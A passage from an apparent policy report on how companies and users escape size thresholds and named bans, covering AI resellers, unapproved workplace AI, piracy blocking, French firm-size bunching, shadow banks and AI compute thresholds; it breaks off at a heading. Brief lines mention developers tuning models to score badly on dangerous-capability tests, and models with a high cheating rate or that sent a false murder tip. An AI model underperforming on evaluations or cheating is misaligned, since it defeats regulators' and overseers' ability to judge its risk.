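For programming, the ranking is reversed. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained similar software to recognise AI-written Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code). By the end of 2024, AI had written an estimated 30.1% of new functions from American contributors and 21.6% from Indian ones, but only 15.4% from Russian and 11.7% from Chinese ones. China's figure may be low partly because some of its programmers use Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub that the study did not cover. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that sanctions matter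 more inside firms than for individuals, which would fit both results, since a scientist can polish an abstract at home but a company's programmer works on systems the employer controls.

People in countries where official access to language models is restricted often use unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 used at least one such reseller. By following those links further, they found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 papers, mostly by authors in places with restricted access, such as China.

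They then tested the 24 models offered by three popular resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether they were the models advertised. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official versions, while others scored lower. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

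The identity test gives probable results, not certain ones, and three popular resellers may not represent the rest. Even so, relative harm, h, looks well above 1 for the user, who may receive worse answers from an unknown operator. It could be below 1 for the harm that American restrictions are meant to prevent, since a rival country gains nothing from a fake model.

Domestic products have since become a more important substitute than resellers. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students, describes them as inevitably filling the gap left by China's ban on foreign services. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the language models that researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model,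 compared with 9.2% of the others, after adjustment for other differences between the papers. Price, language and quality also draw Chinese researchers to these models, so the restrictions may not be the main cause.

The restrictions may also have encouraged Chinese developers to build open alternatives. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that activity around open-source language models grew substantially more among Chinese developers than among American ones after American policy changes. However, Chinese companies also had other reasons to publish their models.

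### Unapproved AI at work

Employers also block tools by name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. "Shadow AI" usually means AI that people use at work without their employer's approval, and most figures on it come from companies with a commercial interest.

Lee, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, reports a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing computer systems. MarketingProfs reports one by Cybernews, a security news site, and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports one by Resume Now, which sells help with writing CVs. Butler (2026) wrote *Shadow AI in government* for Thomson Reuters, which supplies software to public agencies. The largest survey of rule-breaking, of 48,000 people, is by the University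 of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

Two surveys are more independent. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office on *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as law, journalism and software development. Germany's labour ministry funded *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees.

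| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Now | Using AI tools they found themselves | 76% |
| PagerDuty | Using AI tools not allowed at work | 66% |
| Cybernews | Using AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policy | 44% |
| Thomson Reuters | Using AI tools the organisation hasn't sanctioned (government staff) | 27% |
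| Humlum and Vestergaard | Having used a chatbot at work, where the employer took no steps to promote it | About 40% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Using a main AI tool that the employer did not introduce (AI users only) | About two-thirds |

The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. Only PagerDuty and the Melbourne team asked about breaking a rule. An employer may accept a tool that an employee found. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use.

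Bans also seem uncommon. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the Danish research, reports that employers encouraged chatbots for 43% of workers, allowed them for 21%, and prohibited them for only 6%. German employers report less unapproved use than employees do. When the trade association Bitkom surveyed 604 companies, 8% said that private use of AI tools at work was widespread and 17% knew of isolated cases, according to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025). Employers may not know about such use, since 61% of employees in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing that they used AI.

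Restrictions do seem to deter some people. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), an earlier round of the Danish research, found that employer restrictions often held back workers who thought the tool would make them more productive. But none of these surveys shows that blocking a well-known tool made anyone switch to a lesser-known one. They record use at one moment, and an employer may have imposed a ban because its staff were already using many tools.

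A better test would log which AI services staff opened before and after a ban, and compare their use with that of staff at similar companies that had not yet imposed one. Nobody has published such a study. Companies should be able to collect the data, since they already monitor their own computers and *Detecting Shadow AI* presents free software for finding unapproved AI agents on them.

The cost of unapproved use is no better established. IBM, which sells security services, reported in 2025 that data breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unapproved use, but those organisations may also have been careless in other ways.

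### One piracy site or many

Research on copyright shows people switching because of a block. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the best-known piracy site, in 2012, then 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

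After The Pirate Bay alone was blocked, its users visited other piracy sites and VPN services more but did not use legal services more. After the 2014 blocks, users pirated less and used paid subscription services 7% to 12% more. The 2013 blocks had similar results.

When one site is blocked, users can simply switch to the next best known. The Americans who left Pornhub for XVideos and XNXX fit this pattern. Blocking dozens of sites makes each replacement harder to find, and some people decide to pay. In the formula's terms, wider blocking raised coverage and also reduced the migration share, m.

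Staff who lose a popular chatbot can find another in seconds, and in that respect workplace AI resembles piracy. An employer who blocks only ChatGPT should probably expect the Pirate Bay result. One who blocks dozens of tools and supplies a good one has a better chance of the later result, though in the British study the legal services already existed for anyone willing to pay. The Danish figures offer some support for supplying a tool. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided one and trained staff to use it, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, but Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure whether those workers had stopped using other chatbots.

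### Websites that name the crawlers they refuse

Website owners also keep blocklists. They use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which parts of a site to leave alone. These instructions can apply to all crawlers or only to those the owner names. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose text appears in common AI training sets. Within a year, sites had closed off about 5% of all the text in one of these sets, C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

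Sites barred OpenAI's crawlers much more often than those of Google, Meta or the smaller developer Cohere. A site that blocks only the famous crawlers by name leaves its pages open to any company its owner hasn't heard of. Unless the owner names it too, Common Crawl can also copy the site. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies much of the web and gives the archive away, so a developer whose own crawler is blocked may find the same text there.

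A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. TollBit, a company that charges AI developers for access to publishers' sites, estimated that AI crawlers ignored the file in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about crawling, and its data covers only its customers' sites.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. For those crawlers the default works like an approved list, because site owners have to choose to let them in. It is also harder to ignore than a notice asking crawlers to stay away, because Cloudflare refuses their requests. A crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary visitor can still get through if Cloudflare fails to recognise it.

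### Ten platforms closed to Australians under 16

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began on 10 December 2025, covers services whose significant purpose is social interaction between users. The regulator, eSafety, named the ones it considered covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. It can add names as new services grow, so leaving a small app off the list only delays its inclusion. Before the ban started, eSafety had asked Lemon8 and Yope, two of the apps that then rose quickly in the download charts, to assess whether the law applied to them.

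According to the Australian government, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That figure doesn't show how many children left the platforms, because a child can have several accounts, including some long abandoned, and can open a new one with a false age. eSafety's later finding that most children had kept using their accounts is a better measure.

The short-lived surge in downloads of other apps is therefore weak evidence that children would not move to them under a stricter ban. If platforms checked ages well enough to remove most of the children who remain, many more would have a reason to look elsewhere. Some might not need another app, because the ban applies to accounts and children can still watch many YouTube videos without logging in.

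### Official lists and Chinese models

Governments reacted to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025 much as Italy had reacted to ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority acted against it in January. Taiwan told public agencies not to use it, Texas barred it from state devices, and in February Australia ordered federal agencies to remove it from their devices. The Czech Republic barred it from public administration in July. Most of these orders apply to official devices, where an administrator can delete an app and block its website, so they are easier to enforce than a ban on public use.

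Such orders are weak because one name covers so little. In Dunivin's data, 3.0% of the 2026 papers that relied on one family of models used DeepSeek, while 22.0% used Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek made up about one in nine uses of Chinese open-weight models in those papers. Officials don't choose software as scientists do, but an order that names DeepSeek alone would miss most of the Chinese models in circulation.

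A ban on DeepSeek's app doesn't necessarily affect its open-weight models, which other companies can run themselves. Microsoft told the US Senate in May 2025 that it did not let employees use the app, yet it offered a DeepSeek model to customers through its cloud service. The app sends users' data to China, which Microsoft avoids by running the model on its own computers. But this doesn't remove any bias or hidden flaw in the model, so what a government should ban depends on which of these risks it is worried about.

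According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a broader restriction on 20 November 2026 that would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models as an alternative. Their report calls American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk, and its examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

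Barring models by country of origin would cover Qwen and Kimi as well as DeepSeek, and any Chinese model released later, but it would be much harder to check than a ban on an app. A company that builds on an open-weight model may show customers only its own brand, and it may have retrained the model or combined it with others. Contractors would have to find out which model each product they buy uses, including products whose suppliers don't know. The chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years, which is a good reason to start asking suppliers now, whether or not Congress adopts the ban.

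## Do companies stay small, split or leave to escape the rules?

Users can switch to another product if the one they use is blocked by name. Companies can also avoid rules that apply only above a threshold. They can stop growing before they reach it, split into smaller firms, underreport the number it is based on, or leave the country.

Thresholds give companies a reason to avoid the rules because the duties start all at once. Suppose a platform with 44.9 million EU users could attract another 300,000, who would bring in €2 million a year, but the duties that start at 45 million would cost it €5 million a year. Growing would leave it €3 million a year worse off. A platform heading for 60 million users would accept the cost, so the incentive to stay small is strongest for companies that would otherwise end up just over the threshold.

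Economists look for this behaviour by counting companies at each size. Small companies are more common than large ones, so the counts should fall smoothly as size increases. If a rule is holding companies back, there will be more companies than expected just below the size at which it applies, which economists call bunching, and fewer than expected just above it.

### French firms with 49 employees

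The best-known measurement of companies staying small to escape rules concerns French labour law. At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Mass dismissals also became more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used tax records covering about 200,000 manufacturers. In a 2012 draft, they counted 416 manufacturers with 49 employees and only 160 with 50.

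Firm sizes in many countries follow a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the number of firms by the same factor. In France that factor is about 3.5, which predicts 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, but the actual drop was 62%. From about 59 employees the counts follow the same curve again, but at a lower level, because the rules also make large firms smaller than they would otherwise be.

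Garicano and colleagues calculated from the size of that drop that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. Hiring the 50th person triggers the cost for all 50 and adds about a fifth of an average salary, or roughly €6,700, to the firm's yearly costs. The 2.3% estimate depends on how much extra output they assume a firm gets from extra staff. It falls to 0.7% if output grows almost in step with staff and rises to 5.9% if output grows much more slowly.

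Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced GDP by 3.4% and employment by about 140,000 jobs, largely because French wages could not fall far enough to absorb the cost. With fully flexible wages, the GDP loss would be 1.3%. Nearly all of that 1.3% is firms' spending on compliance, which counts as a loss only if works councils and safety committees have no value. They found no sign that workers accept lower pay in return for these bodies, but they acknowledge that fewer accidents could save public money.

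Splitting seems to explain little of the pattern, because firms that belong to no larger group show the same break at 50 employees. A firm with 60 employees could become two firms with 30 each, but each would have to file its own accounts and show that it operated independently. The break was weaker when Garicano and colleagues added together the employees of each group's subsidiaries, which may mean that some groups had split.

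### Small on paper

Many of these firms may not have stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the staff numbers employers declared in their tax returns with counts reconstructed from social security records, which list every employee. The peak at 49 employees appears in the tax returns but not in the social security records.

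Around half of firms declared fewer staff than the records showed even at sizes where they had nothing to gain, probably through careless counting. At 50 employees the share jumped to about 70%, and random mistakes would not explain why firms kept declaring 49. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 staff, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on, with some firms still declaring 49 when they had over 20 more employees than that.

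Firms could avoid having a works council by declaring a false size. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50, but did not jump when the real size did. Garicano and colleagues had thought widespread cheating unlikely, partly because France had about one inspector for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues reply that inspectors look for unregistered workers. The total headcount in the tax return usually has no effect on the tax, so nobody checks it and a false figure brings no fine.

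They conclude that the rules may cost the economy less than the earlier study estimated. But Garicano and colleagues had also tried the social security data and got similar results, since their estimate relies mainly on there being fewer firms above the threshold. The size of the cost therefore remains in dispute. For a regulator, though, under-reporting is in one way worse than firms really stopping at 49 employees, because a firm that falsely reports 49 avoids the duties without giving up growth.

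European platforms also count their own users, but the disputes over Telegram and Stripchat have produced no public evidence that either company adjusted its number to escape the top tier. Other companies reported figures that a company determined to avoid that tier would have trimmed, such as XNXX's 45 million and LinkedIn's 45.2 million logged-in users. An economist could not run the French test on platforms, because too few are near the line and some of those below it publish no figure.

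### Mortgages move to lenders outside the banking rules

Business can also escape a rule without any company changing its size, if customers move to firms that the rule doesn't cover. This happened in American mortgage lending after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so fall outside traditional bank regulation, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015.

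Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied four sources of pressure on banks:

- higher requirements for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses;
- stricter treatment of the right to collect payments on mortgages;
- lawsuits over earlier lending;
- a change of supervisor for some lenders.

Banks cut back more in the parts of the country where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

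Buchak and colleagues built a model of the market to estimate how much each cause contributed to the growth. Seru (2019) explains in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* that they first held both regulation and technology at their 2008 levels, then let each change while the other stayed fixed. Regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%.

The model infers these causes from prices. Shadow banks gained customers without charging less than banks, so the model attributes the gain to rules that held banks back. Online lenders gained customers while charging 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more, so it attributes that gain to a more convenient service. Any other reason for banks to retreat could therefore be counted in the 60% attributed to regulation. Low interest rates may be one such reason. Pandolfo, Acker and An (2025), in *Interest Rates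 and Nonbank Market Share in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that banks lose market share when rates are low, as they were for most of the period. The estimate also changed between drafts. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* gave the 2017 figures as up to 55% for regulation and 35% for technology. Regulation probably caused about half of the growth or somewhat more.

The shift has continued. GAO's *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives figures for loans in federally backed securities, a market of more than $9 trillion:

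| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loans made by nonbanks | 51% | 76% |
| Share of loans serviced by nonbanks (collecting payments and dealing with borrowers) | 27% | 66% |
| Nonbanks among the ten largest servicers | 4 | 7 |

Nonbanks are now the prominent mortgage lenders, but they generally have no federal regulator overseeing their financial soundness. States are mainly responsible for that oversight, and by October 2025 only 15 had adopted all or part of a model set of standards for mortgage servicers, or comparable standards. GAO warns that the failure of a large nonbank, or of several smaller ones, could disrupt the mortgage market and cost the government money.

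Shadow banks did not take over the whole mortgage market. They depend on selling their loans, mostly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages up to a size limit. Banks kept most of the market above that limit because they can fund large loans with deposits and hold them.

Seru also estimates that raising banks' capital requirement from 6% to 7.5% would reduce total lending by only $13 billion. Banks would hold far fewer mortgages, but they would sell more of their loans and shadow banks would lend more. The risk of default would move to the government-backed companies, and so indirectly to taxpayers. Some risk could also return to the banks, since shadow banks get much of their funding from short-term bank loans.

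### Websites that closed their doors to Britain

A website cannot escape the UK's Online Safety Act by staying small, because the basic duties apply to services of every size. It can avoid the Act by blocking British visitors, which Ofcom accepts as an alternative to safety measures. BitChute, a video site known for light moderation, withdrew from the UK in April 2025 (Attenborough, 2025, *BitChute discontinues video-sharing service for UK residents over online censorship laws*). Gab and Kiwi Farms also withdrew that year.

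When a foreign site blocks British visitors, that is a partial success for a regulator with no power over the site. Ofcom has closed investigations into several services that have done this, though it still checks that the blocks remain in place. Its first investigation under the Act was into a suicide forum based abroad. The forum also blocked British internet addresses, but its landing page told British visitors how to get around the block until the forum removed the message. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) describes the block as the most that the Act can achieve, since further changes would affect users worldwide. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block the site either. The block works for the vast majority of British users, but people determined enough to use a VPN can still get in, and they may be among those most at risk.

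Small forums with no record of harm left too. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced in *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025* that the forum would close along with about 300 others on the same system, which together had 275,000 monthly users. The operator had spent 28 years dealing with people who retaliated after being moderated, for example with fake copyright notices, and expected them to use the new law the same way. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* quotes the operator's reason: "the risk to me personally is too high".

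In *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws*, Attenborough (2025) reports that dozens of small forums closed or blocked British users, including lemmy.zip, which is hosted in Finland. A campaigners' list titled *Online Safety Act* includes a Wrexham football fan site dating from the mid-1990s, a hamster forum and a forum for single and divorcing fathers.

These accounts come from the operators and from opponents of the Act, so they are good evidence of what operators decided and weaker evidence that the law required those decisions. Ofcom expected compliance to cost small sites a few thousand pounds at most. But fines can reach £18 million, and someone running a forum as a hobby may reasonably be unwilling to risk one, even if the chance is small.

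The formula for the net cut in harm leaves out this loss because it counts only harm, and the hamster forum did almost none. Nobody has tracked where its members went. If they moved to Facebook or Reddit, the Act sent them towards the prominent platforms, while most of the migration that researchers have studied went the other way.

### AI models just under the line

A developer can keep training compute below a threshold more easily than a user count, because it chooses the compute in advance. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula for a language model's error, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could stop just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the part of the error that training can remove would be only about 1.5% higher. If a developer planning 10^26 FLOP stopped there, that part of the error would be 43% higher. Avoidance is therefore plausible for a mid-sized developer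 near the threshold and unlikely for a leading laboratory.

Distillation and longer reasoning let developers use less training compute without losing much ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that developers could use such techniques to avoid the extra duties. However, there appears to be no confirmed case of a developer training a model just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid the rules, or withholding one from a market because of a compute threshold.

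The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of how common avoidance is, because there are too few models for a pattern to show. Only about 30 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, whereas the French data cover 200,000 firms. If 20 models would naturally fall close to the threshold, ten on each side, and two developers kept theirs below it to avoid the rules, the split would be 12 to eight. But chance alone would put 12 or more below the threshold about a quarter of the time.

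When companies don't disclose their compute, outsiders have to estimate it, and their errors also blur any bunching just below a threshold. In the French study's model, a typical error of about 15% in firm size leaves the bulge below 50 employees visible, but an error of about 50% makes it almost impossible to see.

Two models from the earlier comparison of open and closed systems show why it is hard to tell whether companies deliberately stay below a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training compute was 58% of the EU's threshold and that GPT-5's was 66% of California's 10^26. If the true figures were twice as high, both models would exceed those thresholds. Even precise figures would not reveal the motive. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months before California's law took effect, so avoidance is an unlikely reason for its size, and a limited supply of chips could explain Kimi's.

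Techniques that save training compute also save money, so a developer could use them either to cut costs or to stay out of the EU's strict tier. The model would be the same in both cases, and only the company's own planning records could show which reason it had.

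## How can thresholds be drawn so that less risk falls outside them?

A well-drawn threshold would make a developer's motive irrelevant, because it would cover a dangerous model whatever the reason for its low training compute.

Legislators have five main ways to redraw a threshold. They can let a regulator add risky systems that fall below it, attach duties to features regardless of the service's size, move the threshold or base it on tested abilities, regulate the whole company, or make the duties increase gradually. Risk can end up below a threshold because it was always there, it migrates there, it arrives by diffusion, or a company avoids the rule. Each option helps with some of these four causes and does little about the others.

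Much also depends on what the line measures. Bommasani and colleagues ask three practical questions about any measure: when somebody first knows the number, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The four kinds of threshold they distinguish come out differently:

| Kind | Example outside AI | When the number is known | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
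| Developer | American firms with ten or fewer staff need not keep some injury logs | Before training | Mostly, from company records |
| Cost | American factories need an air permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year | Before training | Only with access to computing records |
| Model | Limits on lead in toys | After training | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Impact | The 45 million users in the Digital Services Act (DSA) | After release | Partly, and developers of open models may not know it themselves |

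No kind of threshold does well on every question, so Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on one number. They also want legislators to be able to change both the measure and its value. In comments on their draft, everyone who wrote about compute thresholds conceded serious flaws, but some still called the thresholds necessary.

### Letting a regulator add smaller systems

The DSA does not let the Commission put a small platform in its top tier for being dangerous. The Commission may use its own evidence to count users, but the count still has to reach 45 million. Similarly, British ministers can rewrite the conditions for Category 1, but Ofcom cannot add a forum that doesn't meet them, even if its taskforce is worried about it.

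The AI Act contains such a power, and a panel of scientists can prompt the Commission to use it. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, though the Commission's AI Office may refuse. A simple majority can issue a formal alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

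Alerts based on concrete risk matter most for small models, because a model that is dangerous but mediocre is hard to designate. Even without a designation, an alert lets the Commission request information, run its own tests on the model and ask for corrective measures.

There appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the compute threshold. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to do so, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The closest working example is the EU's terrorist-content regulation, under which a host of any size can face extra duties after two removal orders in a year.

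A designation power works best against avoidance and diffusion, because the Commission can add a strong model that falls just below the threshold. It works poorly against risk spread over many small systems, because each one needs its own investigation and decision. It would do nothing about a kind of failure that Hacker and colleagues describe, in which many institutions use models trained on similar data and the models make the same mistake at the same time, although none of them would justify designation alone.

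Discretion also makes arbitrary or political choices more likely. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the Act's undefined benchmarks could lead to uneven designations. The Act partly protects against this, since the Commission must apply published criteria and a developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. But the developer must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. For a small company, six months under duties written for the largest laboratories could be very expensive.

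### Duties that follow a feature

Britain is about to try a rule that looks at what a service does. The government laid regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026 that will bar under-16s from holding social media accounts from 26 May 2027. In September it had planned to copy Australia's model, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). The test it announced in December is more specific. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the ban applies to platforms where users can see other users' content and which have either:

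- an infinite feed; or
- features that persuade people to keep going, such as visible likes, posts that expire or recommendation algorithms, together with a prominent way to interact with other users.

The government expects this to cover eleven well-known platforms, including Discord and Pinterest, and Ofcom will publish a full list in May. Irish Legal News' *UK government announces social media ban for under 16s* puts the number at up to 200. That is far more than the ten Australia's regulator named, but a small fraction of the services under the Online Safety Act.

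This ban does not cover livestreaming or contact with strangers, the functions that worry parents most. The government has promised separate regulations on them by May 2027. Those would apply to every service with these functions, including games, unless the service convinces the government that it can manage them safely for children. Kick, the streaming site that European regulators struggled to supervise, is not among the eleven services named in the ban, but a rule on livestreaming would apply to it whatever its size.

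Rules of this kind cover both risk that was always in the tail and risk that arises when users move there. A child who leaves TikTok for an obscure app with the same endless feed is covered by the same rule, at least on paper. The government also plans to stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to people who are not logged in, which would close a gap in Australia's ban. A company can avoid the duty by removing the feature, which is the rule's purpose.

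Thresholds based on features also burden harmless services that share those features. Read literally, the published test would cover a cycling forum that shows likes and lets members reply to each other, and the forum would then need highly effective age checks. The regulations or Ofcom's list may well exclude such sites. If they don't, more volunteers may close their forums, as some did over the Online Safety Act's existing duties.

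### Nudify tools and the images they make

Governments have also begun to regulate nudify tools without a size threshold. The EU amended the AI Act to ban them, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans the sale or supply of an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans the sale or supply of a system if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. The same tests apply to AI-made child abuse material.

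The second situation is more ambitious because it covers general image generators whose developers never meant them to undress anyone. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists safeguards that could count, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on how the developer distributes the system, because a company can watch for misuse when it runs the model on its own website but not when it publishes the weights.

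Someone who downloads an open image model and retrains it to undress people in images may have made a significant modification, in which case the original developer would probably not be responsible. The person who retrained it would then be breaking the law by offering that version to the public, because undressing people is its purpose.

The ban is narrower than the public anger over Grok might suggest. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexually explicit acts, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show none of these. The ban would therefore have missed the bikini pictures typical of Grok's surge in January 2026 (images of children raise separate legal questions). It fits the small nudify apps much better, whereas rules usually fit the famous system and miss the obscure ones.

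The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, regulates publication instead of the tool. Under it, publishing intimate images of someone without consent is a crime, even if the images are AI-made. Since 19 May 2026 the act has also required platforms that host users' material to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which applies however few users a platform has. The duty helps a victim whichever app made the image, but only after somebody has posted it and the victim has found it. Britain announced in December 2025 that it would take the European approach and make it an offence to create or supply nudification tools.

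Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect the number of images. British pornography sites give reason for caution, because all of them had the same duty to check ages, but few of the less-visited ones did. Removing a size threshold extends the law to small operators immediately, but in practice coverage grows only as they comply.

### Moving the line, or testing for ability

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, as the EU's legislators expected. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, say that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that capability benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can change the threshold by itself but has not, though the number has been under discussion since at least the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that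 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission's research arm then published six studies, including one on compute thresholds and another on using a model's reach as a criterion (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

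Updating a threshold can mean raising or lowering it. It should rise as developers train larger models if the aim is to keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but fall as training methods improve if the aim is to keep covering a given level of danger.

The two aims lead to very different thresholds. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, a threshold that tracked the abilities of a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP by 2026. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, a tenth of the largest model's training compute, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the largest model is Grok 4, about a thousand times higher. Only the falling threshold addresses diffusion, but it would cover hundreds of models, and Puri found that a low compute limit catches mostly legitimate work.

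In 2018, the US Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors for fear that the panic would spread. The Federal Reserve had kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but Silicon Valley Bank still faced lighter ones, so that power had not made up for the higher threshold.

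A threshold based on tested ability can stay where it is as better methods bring more models up to it, so regulators do not have to decide whether to raise or lower it. A model that can break into a simulated company network would face strict duties however little compute its developer used. Developers also could not avoid these duties through distillation, because it leaves the ability intact.

The computing needed to test every model need not be expensive, though cost is the usual objection. GLM-5.2 cost $46 a run on the simulated company network. At that price, ten runs for each of the 201 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP in July 2025 would cost about $92,000. The expensive part is paying specialists to build the tests and interpret the results, and tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may need laboratory experts as well. Small developers would pay little if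 a public body did that work once and shared the test, but a company with a few dozen staff might give up releasing models if it had to commission its own.

Deciding what counts as passing is harder. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a test for dangerous capabilities without making it safer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still help to define what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make developers disclose them without requiring any particular one. That would help a regulator compare two companies' results, but a threshold with legal consequences needs a fixed test run by someone other than the developer.

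No law in force yet sets such a threshold. Companies have come closest, with voluntary safety frameworks in which they promise to add protections when their models reach specified capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues think these frameworks could become a basis for agreement if outside auditors harmonised them.

### Rules for the whole company

A rule can also apply to a developer and cover everything it sells. That would include small models from large firms, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a high cheating rate, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip.

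Banking rules already work this way, since the asset threshold applies to the bank and not to its individual loans. AI laws do so only partly. California's SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which makes the threshold harder to avoid by splitting up the company. But the safety framework it requires covers the company's frontier models, so a small model distilled from one of them can remain outside.

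Extending the duties to every product would deal with diffusion inside large companies and remove much of the reason to keep a particular model under the compute threshold, but it would not deal with diffusion to other companies. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size for this reason. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount, while a headcount or revenue threshold would capture a car maker that is only experimenting with AI. Annual spending on AI development would be a better measure than either, though companies would argue about what counts as such spending.

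The main drawback of covering all of a large company's models is wasted effort on harmless products. The company may sell dozens of small models, and a speech transcriber does not need the same tests as an agent that can run commands on a customer's computer. A sensible rule would require the company to explain which models it tested and why, and let the regulator challenge the explanation.

### Duties that rise gradually

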